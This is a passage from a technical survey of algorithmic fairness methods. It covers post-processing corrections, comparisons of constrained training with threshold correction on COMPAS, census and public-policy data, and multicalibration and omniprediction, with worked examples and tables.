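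### Income, heart disease and COMPAS

Pleiss and colleagues tried the correction on three datasets and compared it with equalized odds, which does not preserve calibration.

| Task | Groups | Cost equalized | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting income above $50,000 | Women and men | Generalized false negatives | Feasible, but the false positive gap widened |
| Predicting a heart condition | Middle-aged adults and seniors | False negatives weighted three times as heavily as false positives | Feasible with little change |
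| Predicting reoffending with COMPAS | Black and white defendants | Generalized false positives | Infeasible |

In the income task, women with high salaries were given scores that were too low more often than men with high salaries were, which could lead recruiters to underestimate them. The corrector therefore withheld scores from men. This matched the false negative rates of men and women and kept the scores close to calibrated, but it increased the overall error and the gap in false positive rates. The equalized-odds correction approximately matched both error rates, but women's scores were no longer calibrated.

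The heart data covered 906 adults in four places. The two age groups already had almost equal weighted error rates, so they needed little correction. Pleiss and colleagues considered this the only one of the three cases where the method might be viable. The groups still experienced different kinds of error, because weighted error rates can be equal when one group has more false alarms and the other has more missed cases.

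On COMPAS, Black defendants had a higher generalized false positive rate than white defendants, so to equalize the rates, the corrector would have had to make white defendants' scores worse. But even giving every white defendant the white base rate as a score would not have raised their false positive rate enough.

The correction is feasible only if the generalized false positive rate for Black defendants is no higher than the white base rate, which is the highest rate a calibrated score can produce for white defendants. The rate for Black defendants is their mean squared error divided by $1-\mu$, where $\mu$ is their base rate. With the base rates in ProPublica's data, their mean squared error can be at most $0.49\times0.39\approx0.19$. Predicting the base rate for every Black defendant would produce an error of 0.25, so the score would have to remove almost a quarter of that error, and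 COMPAS predicts too weakly to do so. Pleiss and colleagues concluded that the most useful change would be a better predictor for Black defendants, from more data or more informative features.

### Calibrated scores with equal-error decisions

The impossibility theorems require calibration and equal error rates of the same output. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, instead require calibration of the score and equal error rates only of the decisions based on it. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose score is at least $t$. They proved that a given set of decisions can come from calibrated scores and this common cutoff exactly when, in each group, the repayment rate is at least $t$ among approved people and would be below $t$ among refused people.

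The lending example meets this condition. The best equalized-odds rule from the previous section gives both groups a true positive rate of 65.9% and a false positive rate of 16.5%. The corrector can apply this rule first, then set each person's score to the repayment rate among people in their group who received the same decision.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| New score of approved people | 0.80 | 0.71 |
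| New score of refused people | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Mean squared error, before and after | 0.16, 0.19 | 0.16, 0.18 |

These scores are calibrated within groups, and a lender who applies a cutoff of 0.5 to everyone makes decisions that satisfy equalized odds. Accuracy is 75.8%, the same as for equalized odds alone, so adding calibration does not reduce accuracy further. The generalized error rates still differ between groups, as the theorem requires.

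The solution depends on the cutoff. If the lender needed a repayment chance above 71%, it could satisfy both criteria in this example only by approving nobody. Better features widen the range of cutoffs that work. The solution also works only if the lender doesn't use the original scores. About nine people in A whose original score was 0.8 now have 0.29, and a lender who could still see the 0.8 would want to approve them. The method therefore suits a vendor or regulator that controls what the lender sees. A bank that corrects its own scores would have to commit to ignoring the old ones.

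On COMPAS, Reich and Vijaykumar found that their method could eliminate the gaps in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. This does not contradict the experiment in which Pleiss and colleagues found their fairness condition infeasible. They required non-reoffenders of both races to have the same average score, which is stricter than requiring equal error rates at one cutoff. In a lending experiment with applicants of different educational backgrounds, Reich and Vijaykumar's method earned a lender more profit than leaving out sensitive features did, and creditworthy applicants in every group were more likely to get loans.

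### Choosing a criterion by how people use the score

When calibration and equal error rates can't both hold, the choice between them can depend on how mistakes affect people. Chouldechova considered a sentencing policy that gives low-risk defendants a minimum penalty and high-risk defendants a maximum one. Under this policy, the average difference in penalty between non-reoffenders of two races equals the gap in their false positive rates times the difference between the two penalties. With COMPAS's error rates and penalties 12 months apart, Black non-reoffenders would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white non-reoffenders, a disparity that calibration does not prevent.

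Some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help to avoid reoffending. Chouldechova gives the example of the PCRA, a tool that US federal courts use for supervision after conviction. With this use, a false positive may benefit the person, while a false negative may deny them help. If Broward County had used COMPAS this way, white reoffenders would have had more reason to complain, because COMPAS rated 48% of them low risk. The same error rates can therefore disadvantage either group, depending on whether a high-risk label leads to help or punishment.

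Kleinberg and colleagues suggested keeping calibration and equalizing average scores only in the outcome class where errors are more harmful. Pleiss and colleagues then found a way to satisfy this kind of constraint, with the drawbacks already described. Smola and Smola also argue that the choice should depend on the social setting, for example by giving priority to equal error rates in criminal justice but to demographic parity in hiring. The 1991 ban on adjusting test scores limits how a US employer could pursue demographic parity.

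Demographic parity, which requires a score to have the same distribution in both groups, also conflicts with calibration when base rates differ, because a calibrated score's average in each group equals that group's base rate. Smola and Smola also show that, if base rates differ, a score with the same distribution in both groups, overall and within each outcome class, carries no information about the outcome.

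### Changing what depends on the decision

All these results take base rates as fixed. In 2026, *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* examined what happens if people choose their behavior knowing how an institution will classify them. In its model, each person can comply with a rule, such as a tax law, at a private cost $c$. A favorable decision, such as avoiding an audit, is worth $r$, which the paper calls the stakes. Complying raises the chance of a favorable decision from the false positive rate to the true positive rate, so a person complies if

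$$c\le r\,(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}).$$

The institution first equalizes error rates by randomized post-processing. It then sets the stakes for each group so that the same share of people complies in each, which makes the base rates equal. A favorable decision then carries the same information in both groups, and the conflict that follows from Chouldechova's identity disappears.

Suppose compliance costs follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1 in both groups and an average of 0 in X and 1 in Y. Without any incentive, 50% of X and 16% of Y comply. If the true positive rate is 0.5 above the false positive rate, setting the stakes at 0 for X and 2 for Y brings compliance to 50% in both groups. But the same decision then has different consequences for the two groups. The paper proves that this is unavoidable when one group's costs are higher throughout the distribution.

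Equal stakes are sometimes enough. If X's costs have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, stakes of 4 for everyone bring compliance to 84% in both groups. But if Y's average cost is also −1 instead of 1, equal stakes work only if the institution rewards people for breaking the rule, and compliance falls to 16% in both groups. The institution can avoid this only if some reward for compliance, zero or higher, would lead equal shares of both groups to comply.

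This result is an existence proof, with no data on how strongly people respond. It applies to continuing choices, such as tax compliance, but not to a medical diagnosis or a past crime. The institution must also control the stakes and have the right to vary them. Many governments already vary them by income, through means-tested benefits and income-scaled fines. A US lender that offered better terms to borrowers of one race to encourage repayment would conflict with Regulation B.

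## Whether retraining beats correction, 2017 to 2025

Someone who controls a model's training can build a fairness constraint into it instead of correcting the finished scores. For years, many researchers assumed constrained training gives better accuracy at the same level of fairness, because training can search all the features for a fair model while a corrector may have only the score and the group. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, mention hundreds of papers that claimed to improve on the threshold method of Hardt and colleagues. The overview *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes constrained training as typically achieving the best trade-off.

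### A model that discards what the corrector needs

The assumption has some support in theory. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, constructed a case where correcting the most accurate model gives a far worse result than training a fair one. Suppose half of all applicants repay. Group membership matches the outcome for 90% of people, so 90% of repayers are in group 1 and 90% of defaulters are in group 0. A yes-or-no feature $X$ matches the outcome for 80% of people, and $X$ is independent of the group once the outcome is known. The true probabilities of repaying are:

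| | $X=1$ | $X=0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 97% | 69% |
| Group 0 | 31% | 3% |

The yes-or-no model with the fewest errors ignores $X$, approves everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0, and is right 90% of the time. But its decisions contain no information beyond the group, so a corrector can only choose one approval probability for each group. Equalized odds requires the two probabilities to be equal, which leaves the corrected model right 50% of the time. Approving everyone with $X=1$ also satisfies equalized odds and is right 80% of the time.

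The optimality theorem of Hardt and colleagues does not apply here because it assumes that the corrector starts with the best possible predictor. The model in this example makes the fewest errors, but it outputs only whether each person's probability is above 0.5. With the true probabilities, a corrector could approve people above 0.8 in group 1 and above 0.2 in group 0, which selects exactly those with $X=1$. The same failure occurs with hinge loss, which support vector machines minimize. It does not occur with squared error if the model can take any form, because minimizing squared error yields the true probabilities.

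Restricting the form of the model brings the problem back. If a linear model may use only one feature, minimizing squared error selects group membership as that feature and gives the two groups scores of 0.9 and 0.1. These scores are calibrated within groups and have a mean squared error of 0.09. The only fair correction gives everyone 0.5, which raises the error to 0.25, while a fair model that uses $X$ instead has an error of 0.16.

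Woodworth and colleagues concluded that training generally has to take fairness into account, but their own method still ends with a correction. It trains a model under an approximate fairness constraint on half the data, then uses the other half to reduce the remaining gap. Their examples prove that correction can fail badly, but the examples depend on a model that ignores a very informative feature. Only experiments can show how often real models do that.

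### Four programs with limited places

In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) tested group thresholds on four problems. Three came from their earlier work with government agencies, and they built the fourth from public data.

| Problem | Places | Base rate | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach to people at risk of returning to jail, Johnson County, Kansas | 500 | 12% | Race |
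| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | 500 | 43% | Neighborhood income |
| Support for students at risk of dropping out, El Salvador | 10,000 | 25% | Age relative to grade |
| Help for school projects at risk of missing their funding goal, DonorsChoose | 1,000 | 24% | School poverty |

Each program helps the people or properties with the highest scores until its places run out. The researchers aimed for equal opportunity. They used an earlier cohort with known outcomes to work out how many places each group should get, then applied those numbers to a later cohort.

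Before the correction, disparities in true positive rates ranged from 50% to 250%. The correction removed most of them. In Johnson County, the true positive rate for white people had been 40–100% higher than for Black people, and afterwards the two were nearly equal. Results for Hispanic people, about 11% of each cohort, varied more. Precision, the share of selected cases that had the outcome, changed by less than one percentage point in all four problems. With only five to ten test periods per problem, the study could have missed small losses of precision, but these would hardly matter to the programs.

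Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that limited places help because they make the cutoff high, and people with the outcome are common on both sides of a high cutoff. When the number of places is fixed, correction moves a place from someone in one group to someone in another. If both have the same score, the swap doesn't lower precision on average. The loss grows only as the groups' cutoffs move apart. Suppose a cutoff of 0.60 becomes 0.65 in one group and 0.55 in the other, and 50 of 500 places move from the first group to the second. If scores are accurate and evenly spread near the cutoff, each swap replaces someone at about 0.625 with someone at about 0.575. The program then reaches 2.5 fewer people who need it on average, and precision falls by half a percentage point. In the two-group lending example, by contrast, every swap replaces a score of 0.8 with one of 0.2, so equal opportunity with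 80 loans lowers precision from 80% to 74%.

Scarcity also keeps the gaps between groups small in absolute terms. El Salvador's model was twice as precise as random selection, so about 5,000 of its 10,000 places went to students who would drop out. About 75,000 students would drop out in total, so the overall true positive rate was only about 7%, and even a large ratio between groups' rates was a gap of a few percentage points. Rodolfa and colleagues expect fairness correction to reduce accuracy more in programs that reach further down the ranked list, or where the features predict much worse for one group.

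*An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani, 2021) compared group thresholds with other methods on the same four problems. Only methods that used group thresholds removed the disparities consistently. Resampling the training data helped in only some problems. Choosing the fairest of many trained models lowered precision by nearly half in the DonorsChoose problem. Constrained training reduced disparities slightly in three problems and increased them in the fourth. But this was a poor test of constrained training, because the method equalized error rates at its own cutoff and the programs used a much higher one.

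Combining the approaches, as Woodworth and colleagues had proposed, brought little benefit. Lamba and colleagues found that thresholds also worked on models already treated with another method, but the results were no more accurate than with thresholds alone. In *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, models trained under a constraint and then corrected generally performed between those that were only constrained and those that were only corrected.

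### Comparing methods on equal terms

Cruz and Hardt (a coauthor of the original threshold method) argued that two errors had biased earlier comparisons. Researchers usually corrected scores until error rates were exactly equal across groups, but compared the results with constrained models whose error rates still differed. They also compared methods built on different underlying models, so a better learning algorithm could look like a better way to achieve fairness.

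To fix the first error, they wrote a linear program for approximate equalized odds. The corrector sets the largest allowed gap, $r$, and chooses a false and a true positive rate for each group from the region that its ROC curve makes available. If a false positive costs $c_{FP}$ and a false negative $c_{FN}$, the program minimizes

$$\sum_g \Big[c_{FP}\,P(G=g,Y=0)\,\mathrm{FPR}_g+c_{FN}\,P(G=g,Y=1)\,(1-\mathrm{TPR}_g)\Big]$$

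subject to

$$|\mathrm{FPR}_g-\mathrm{FPR}_h|\le r,\qquad |\mathrm{TPR}_g-\mathrm{TPR}_h|\le r$$

for every pair of groups. A larger $r$ lets each group stay closer to its own best point and reduces the need for random decisions.

In the lending example, allowing gaps of 5 percentage points instead of requiring exact equality reduces the number of changed decisions from 14.1 to 8.8 and raises accuracy from 75.8% to 77.4%. A constrained model allowed 5-point gaps could therefore appear 1.6 points more accurate than post-processing held to exact equality, even if the two methods are equally accurate when allowed the same gaps.

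Cruz and Hardt address the second error with a procedure they call unprocessing. It keeps the scores of a model trained for fairness but chooses a new threshold for each group to maximize accuracy, with no limit on the gap. This shows how accurate the model could have been without the constraint. A researcher can then compare its scores with those of an ordinary model, or correct both models to the same gap and compare the results.

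The study tested 20 methods. Four were ordinary learning algorithms, including gradient boosting, which builds many decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. The other 16 each combined an ordinary algorithm with one of five fairness methods that change the data or the training. In each of 11 scenarios, the researchers trained 50 models per method with different settings, or 1,000 models per scenario. Ten scenarios used US census data to predict income, commuting time, public health coverage, moving house or employment, with each of these five tasks run once with four racial groups and once with two. The last scenario used 49,075 records from a medical-spending survey to predict heavy use of health services.

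In each scenario, the researchers picked the model that was most accurate after unprocessing, regardless of fairness, and corrected it for each of a range of allowed gaps between groups. On new data, the corrected model matched or beat all 1,000 others at every allowed gap, within the margin of error. Solving the linear program usually took a few seconds, while some constrained training took 10 to 100 times as long as ordinary training.

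Some scenarios were stronger tests than others. With two racial groups, the best models for predicting whether someone had moved or was employed already had gaps below one percentage point before any correction, so there was little to compare. Results on the medical data had wide margins of error. The income task with four groups was more demanding, since the uncorrected model had a gap of 38 percentage points.

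### Where the result may not hold

All 11,000 models used tabular data. Cruz and Hardt think that gradient boosting on such data probably comes close to the best possible predictor, which would explain why Woodworth's counterexamples never appeared. They could not check this directly, since nobody knows the true probabilities. (Multicalibration, which a corrector can test, partly substitutes for a best possible score.)

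Their result applies to the most accurate of 1,000 models, while a bank or college usually has only the one its vendor supplies. In three of the five census tasks with four groups, the best scores came from a model trained with a fairness method and then unprocessed. If a vendor's model is mediocre, correcting it may give worse results than training a better one.

Group thresholds also require knowing each person's group at the time of the decision. Constrained training can avoid this by using group labels only during training, a difference that matters under US credit and employment law. The study covered only equalized odds, so its results provide little evidence about other criteria.

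### Fitting a correction to the old scores

Eberhard, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models*, turned a training method into a correction. In adversarial debiasing, a second model tries to guess each person's group from the score, and training penalizes the main model when the guesses succeed. If $U$ is this penalty and $\lambda$ its weight, training with squared error minimizes

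$$E(Y-S')^2+\lambda\,U(S').$$

Their "fairness adjuster" leaves the original model alone and trains another model to adjust its scores, replacing the outcome $Y$ with the old score $S$:

$$E(S'-S)^2+\lambda\,U(S').$$

The first term is now the size of the correction. Fitting the adjuster requires people's features and groups but not their outcomes, so a lender could use data on recent borrowers whose loans are not yet due.

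Both formulas have the same solution if $S$ is the best possible predictor, by the second identity in the first section. If $S$ is imperfect, the solutions can differ, because only training on outcomes can fix errors in the original model while making it fairer. Eberhard and colleagues also prove that the solutions are the same in ordinary linear regression when all the models use the same features and the penalty is convex, even if the original model is imperfect.

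The paper compared the two methods on three standard datasets, using gradient-boosted trees and the log-loss version of these formulas. It tuned both methods until the two groups received favorable predictions at about the same rate. The paper calls this equalized odds, but it is demographic parity.

| | German Credit (age) | Adult (sex) | COMPAS (race) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original model | 70.55% | 80.36% | 66.29% |
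| Accuracy, adversarial debiasing | 69.80% | 78.02% | 65.88% |
| Accuracy, fairness adjuster | 69.77% | 77.95% | 65.84% |
| Ratio of favorable rates, original model | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Ratio of favorable rates, fairness adjuster | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.01 |

The adjuster's accuracy was within 0.07 percentage points of that of adversarial debiasing on every dataset. On Adult, where the original model predicted a high income for almost no women, both methods lost more than 2 points of accuracy.

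The datasets provide weak evidence, however. Cruz and Hardt had avoided COMPAS because it has measurement bias and some of its features leak information about the outcome. They also rejected German Credit, which has only 1,000 cases from the 1970s.

### Images, text and language models

Evidence from other kinds of data is more mixed. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026), whose tests include photographs of faces, proposes training a model with later correction in mind. This method gave better trade-offs between fairness and accuracy than ordinary post-processing for demographic parity, and it matched or sometimes beat constrained training.

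Sakata and Fukuchi's method changes how people's scores are distributed. Strict parity moves the groups' thresholds away from 0.5, which reverses some decisions that were probably right. When the corrector allows a larger gap between groups, the thresholds move back toward 0.5 and restore some of those decisions. A small relaxation recovers a lot of accuracy if many people's scores lie close to the strict thresholds, so the method trains the model's internal features to put them there. A vendor could train such a model once and let each customer choose its own level of parity, but a customer could not apply the method to a finished model.

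Sakata and Fukuchi note that the theory is still less complete for yes-or-no decisions than for predicting quantities, such as income in dollars. For quantities, their paper *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (2025) proves that correcting an ordinary regression model can achieve the lowest worst-case error of any method under demographic parity. Developers can therefore focus on improving the ordinary model and correct it afterwards.

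Training and correction are harder to tell apart with language models. Xian and colleagues leave the language model unchanged and prompt it to estimate both the outcome and the person's group. They then train a small fair classifier on those probabilities, using either constrained training or post-processing. In tests on three tabular and two text datasets, this worked better than training fair classifiers on the raw tabular features or on embeddings, the language model's internal representations of its input. The advantage was clearest when labeled cases were scarce, because a classifier with few inputs needs fewer examples. The tests did not compare this approach with retraining the language model itself.

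## Multicalibration: correcting many overlapping groups at once, 2018 to 2026

The corrections described so far put each person in exactly one group, but people belong to many groups, and maps fitted separately to each group can give the same person different scores. Suppose a hospital has equal numbers of younger women, older women, younger men and older men, and its model gives every patient a 0.4 chance of readmission. The true rates are 60%, 40%, 40% and 20%. The score is calibrated overall, but it is too low for women, 50% of whom are readmitted, and too high for older patients, 30% of whom are. A map fitted to women changes 0.4 to 0.5, and a map fitted to older patients changes it to 0.3, so older women could get either score. If the hospital gives them 0.3, women's scores still average 0.4, 10 percentage points too low. If it gives them 0.5, older patients' scores still average 0.4,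 10 points too high.

The hospital could fit a separate map to each of the four combinations. But 20 yes-or-no attributes produce over a million combinations, most of which would contain nobody in the held-out data. Okoroafor (2026) points out in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* that separate recalibration fails when groups overlap or are too numerous to list.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed multicalibration as a solution. The corrector chooses a collection of groups in advance, such as every group that a combination of four attributes can describe, and requires the scores to be calibrated within each one. If the collection includes a group made up of the most creditworthy members of a protected group, a lender can no longer give everyone in the protected group its average score.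 The collection has to be limited, because if it contained every possible set of people, each person would be a group and each score would have to equal that person's exact probability.

### The algorithm

The corrector sets a tolerance $\alpha$ and a bin width $\lambda$, then proceeds as follows.

1. Cut the range of scores into bins of width $\lambda$.
2. For each group and bin, find the group's members whose scores lie in that bin. Call them a slice, and skip it if it holds less than a share $\alpha\lambda$ of the group.
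3. Compare the slice's average score with its outcome rate in the held-out data. If they differ by more than $\alpha$, add the difference to every score in the slice. Set any score that leaves the range from 0 to 1 to the nearer limit.
4. Repeat until every slice is within the tolerance, then replace the scores in each bin with their average.

The published algorithm starts by giving everyone a score of 0.5, but it can start from a vendor's scores instead. In the hospital example, where the two groups are women and older patients, the algorithm can finish after shifting scores four times.

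| | True rate | Start | Women at 0.4 | Older patients at 0.4 | Older patients at 0.5 | Women at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger women | 60% | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Older women | 40% | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Younger men | 40% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Older men | 20% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Mean squared error | | 0.24 | 0.235 | 0.225 | 0.2225 | 0.22 |

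The first shift makes older women's scores less accurate, and the third corrects them. Here the algorithm recovers all four true rates, although it was not set to check older women separately. With more varied patients, it would usually stop well before reaching the true probabilities, because it only has to get the averages right.

To score a new patient, the hospital applies the saved shifts in order. This requires the features that define the groups, whereas a calibration map requires only the old score.

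### Why it stops

Each shift could undo earlier ones, so it isn't obvious that the process ever ends. The proof tracks mean squared error. Take a slice that makes up a share $w$ of the population, and let $\Delta$ be its outcome rate minus its average score. Adding $\Delta$ to every score in the slice changes the mean squared error by

$$w\left(-2\Delta\,E[Y-S\mid\text{slice}]+\Delta^2\right)=-w\Delta^2,$$

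because the expectation inside the brackets is $\Delta$ itself. Moving a score back to 0 or 1 can only lower the error further, since every true probability lies between those limits.

The algorithm shifts a slice only if $|\Delta|>\alpha$. If every group makes up at least a share $\gamma$ of the population, every slice has $w\ge\alpha\lambda\gamma$, so each shift lowers the error by at least $\alpha^3\lambda\gamma$. The error starts at 1 or less and can't fall below 0, so the algorithm makes at most $1/(\alpha^3\lambda\gamma)$ shifts, however many groups the collection contains.

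This bound is for the worst case. It is 384,000 shifts when $\alpha=\lambda=0.05$, each group contains at least a tenth of the population, and the starting error is 0.24.

The corrector has to estimate $\Delta$ from data. If the estimate is off by $\eta$, the error falls by $w(\Delta^2-\eta^2)$, so a shift still helps as long as the estimate is off by less than the gap. The slices also depend on earlier shifts, so a corrector who keeps checking them against the same held-out cases gradually fits the noise in those cases. Drawing new cases for every check would avoid this but waste data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead borrowed a technique from differential privacy, which limits how much an answer can reveal about any one case. Their procedure returns a number only when a slice's average is clearly off, and it adds a little random noise to the comparison.

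### What happens to accuracy

The proof also limits how far the scores can move. If the corrector has the true rates, the mean squared changes from each shift add up to at most the total fall in mean squared error. That fall can't exceed the old score's mean squared distance from the best possible predictor. In the hospital example, the fall and the distance are both 0.02.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues get a tighter link between the original and final scores by adding the bins of the old score to the collection of groups. Among people with old score $v$ and new score $u$, about a share $u$ then have the outcome, so replacing $v$ with $u$ is ordinary recalibration. By the first identity in the first section, the error falls by the mean squared change. Allowing for the tolerances, it falls by at least

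$$E(S'-S)^2-(4\alpha+\lambda).$$

A large change to the scores therefore means a large gain in accuracy. But with $\alpha=\lambda=0.01$, the allowance for tolerances is 0.05, about a fifth of the hospital's starting error, so the guarantee does not rule out a noticeable loss of accuracy when the corrections are small.

Multicalibration leaves error rates unequal when risk differs between groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues think this is right for a company that predicts genetic disorders. Tay-Sachs disease is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population, and lowering Ashkenazi Jews' predicted risk to equalize false positive rates would harm them. The company should instead look for what distinguishes higher and lower risks within each population. But multicalibration treats recorded outcomes as correct, so it can't fix data that reflect discrimination. It also can't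 identify the creditworthy members of a group if no feature distinguishes them.

### Searching for groups that the model gets wrong

With 100 yes-or-no attributes, combinations of four define more than 60 million groups, too many to check one by one after every score adjustment. A corrector can train a simple model, called an auditor, to predict the error $S-Y$ from people's features. If the auditor predicts the error better than chance on new cases, it has found people whose scores are systematically too high or too low, and the corrector can adjust those scores even if the people don't match any predefined group.

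The auditor only has to find some pattern whenever a group in the collection has a clear one, a task computer scientists call weak agnostic learning. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that this task and multicalibration are equally hard, up to polynomial factors. Standard cryptographic assumptions imply that no fast auditor for rich collections works on every dataset. In practice, correctors use ordinary methods such as shallow decision trees, which may miss some groups.

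### Multiaccuracy and the face classifiers

Multiaccuracy requires only that scores be right on average in every group, without dividing them into bins. It permits errors that multicalibration does not. For example, if everyone in a group has a true probability of 0.5, a model can score half of them 1 and the other half 0 and still be right on average.

Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, introduced Multiaccuracy Boost, a correction that needs only the model's outputs and a modest set of labelled cases. In each round, an auditor $h$ looks for errors among everyone, among people whom the original model scored above 0.5, and among the rest. The algorithm finds the strongest pattern of errors and multiplies the scores there by a factor proportional to $e^{-\eta h(x)}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. This lowers scores that the auditor estimates are too high and raises those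 it estimates are too low. The algorithm stops when no pattern exceeds the tolerance.

To test the correction method, the researchers trained a network on more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities to classify faces as male or female. It was 98.4% accurate on similar photographs, but much less accurate for women on two other sets, LFW+a and the more balanced PPB. The auditor had no information about race or skin color and worked from a compressed version of each image. The researchers compared the correction with retraining the network's last two layers on the same labelled cases, which requires access to the network's internals. The table gives error rates.

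| | Everyone | Women | Men | Black or dark-skinned women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW+a, original | 5.4% | 23.1% | 0.7% | 20.4% |
| LFW+a, corrected | 4.1% | 11.3% | 3.2% | 8.2% |
| LFW+a, retrained | 3.8% | 11.2% | 1.9% | 11.6% |
| PPB, original | 9.9% | 21.6% | 0.4% | 39.8% |
| PPB, corrected | 3.9% | 6.5% | 1.8% | 12.5% |
| PPB, retrained | 2.2% | 3.8% | 0.9% | 6.8% |

The correction at least halved women's error rates on both sets, using only 855 labelled faces for PPB. Retraining did better overall, but its advantage shrank as the number of labelled cases fell, and the correction could do better when there were very few. The groups are small. PPB's test set had 415 people, and the correction reduced mistakes on dark-skinned women from about 35 to 11.

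The auditor can also help people understand a model's mistakes. On PPB, the faces with the strongest signal in the first round were all women, both Black and white. In the second round they were all dark-skinned women, the group on which the model performed worst, although the auditor received no labels for that group.

Men's error rates rose on both sets, from 0.7% to 3.2% on LFW+a. Kim and colleagues prove a "do-no-harm" guarantee, but it is weak. It allows the new error rate in any group that the auditor checks to be up to three times the old one plus $4\beta$, where $\beta$ depends on the tolerance and the size of the group. With $\beta=0.01$, an error rate of 0.7% could rise to 6.1%. They describe this bound as very pessimistic, but men's error rate on LFW+a still more than quadrupled.

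### One score for many decisions

A hospital may use the same risk score to decide who should take aspirin and who needs a cardiac catheter. Mistakes have very different costs in the two cases. If a false positive costs $c_{FP}$ and a false negative $c_{FN}$, someone who knew the true probabilities would treat everyone above

$$\frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}.$$

If missing a case is 19 times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily, that threshold is 5%. If the two are equally bad, it is 50%.

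An ordinary model may not support both decisions, even after recalibration. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, in which the true probability is $x_1/(x_1+x_2)$. At a threshold of 50%, the best rule is to treat people with $x_1>x_2$. At 20%, it is to treat those with $x_1>x_2/4$. Both rules are linear, but they weight the features differently and so rank people differently, and a calibration map can't turn one ranking into the other.

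A score is an omnipredictor if, for every loss in some family, a simple transformation of the score does about as well as the best rule in a chosen class $C$. "Omnipredictors" proves that a score multicalibrated for $C$ has this property for all convex losses that meet mild conditions. Here multicalibration means that, among people with the same score, no rule in $C$ makes recommendations that are correlated with the outcome.

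The reason takes only a few steps. Take the people with score $v$, and let $c(X)$ be the action that some rule recommends for each of them, with average $\bar c$. Since the recommendations are uncorrelated with the outcome, they average $\bar c$ both among people who have it and among people who don't. With a convex loss, replacing varied actions by their average can't raise the expected loss, so

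$$E[\ell(Y,c(X))\mid S=v]\;\ge\;v\,\ell(1,\bar c)+(1-v)\,\ell(0,\bar c).$$

The right side is the loss from giving everyone with score $v$ the same action, $\bar c$. The hospital can do at least as well by choosing the best action for a probability of $v$, and it needs only the score and the costs to find that action. It can do this years later, for a treatment that did not exist when the vendor trained the model.

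Gopalan and colleagues also showed that the guarantee can fail for non-convex losses. Later work extended the guarantee to these losses and weakened the requirement. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) describes a theorem that needs only overall calibration and a form of multiaccuracy that replaces groups with tests built from the losses and rules of interest. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) replaces full calibration with a weaker condition called "proper calibration".

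### Fair thresholds for overlapping groups

The threshold method of Hardt and colleagues needs groups that don't overlap. With 20 overlapping groups, a corrector might have to find thresholds for over a million combinations of groups. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) showed that the corrector can use 20 numbers instead.

Suppose the aim is to equalize false positive rates. The corrector gives each group $g$ a weight $\lambda_g$, which raises the cost of a false positive in groups where the rate is too high and lowers it where the rate is too low. For a given person, a false positive then costs $1+a$ instead of 1, with

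$$a=\sum_g\lambda_g\,(g(x)-\beta_g),$$

where $g(x)$ is 1 for members of the group and 0 for others, and $\beta_g$ is the group's share of all people without the outcome. A positive decision for someone with probability $p$ has an expected cost of $(1-p)(1+a)$, and a negative one costs $p$. As long as $2+a$ is positive, the best rule gives the positive decision if

$$p>\frac{1+a}{2+a}.$$

The threshold is the usual 0.5 when $a=0$ and 0.6 when $a=0.5$. An older woman's threshold depends on both the weights for women and those for older people, so older women don't need a separately fitted threshold.

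The corrector finds the weights by repeatedly adjusting them and measuring the remaining gaps. This takes no new labels, because the expected number of false positives can be computed from the scores. An institution can therefore tighten the fairness requirement, drop it or switch to another without retraining. This works only if the scores are accurate where the corrector relies on them, so Globus-Harris and colleagues require multicalibration for the groups, for the rules they want to compete with, for combinations of the two, and for the sets of people that the thresholds select.

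They tested the method on Pennsylvania census data with overlapping groups defined by sex and race, using a boosted-tree model that had not been multicalibrated. The largest gap was 0.0098, just under the limit of 0.01, and the error rate was 19.9%. But the method multiplies each group's gap in false positive rate by the share of the population who belong to the group and don't have the outcome. If that share is 2%, the group's false positive rate could be 50 percentage points above the average and still meet the limit. The final rule also picks at random among the 2,000 rules tried along the way and, like other group thresholds, requires knowing each person's group at the time of the decision.

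### How many labelled cases it takes

Researchers now mostly measure multicalibration error as the largest value, over all groups in the collection, of

$$\sum_v\big|E[\,g(X)\,\mathbf 1\{S=v\}\,(v-Y)\,]\big|,$$

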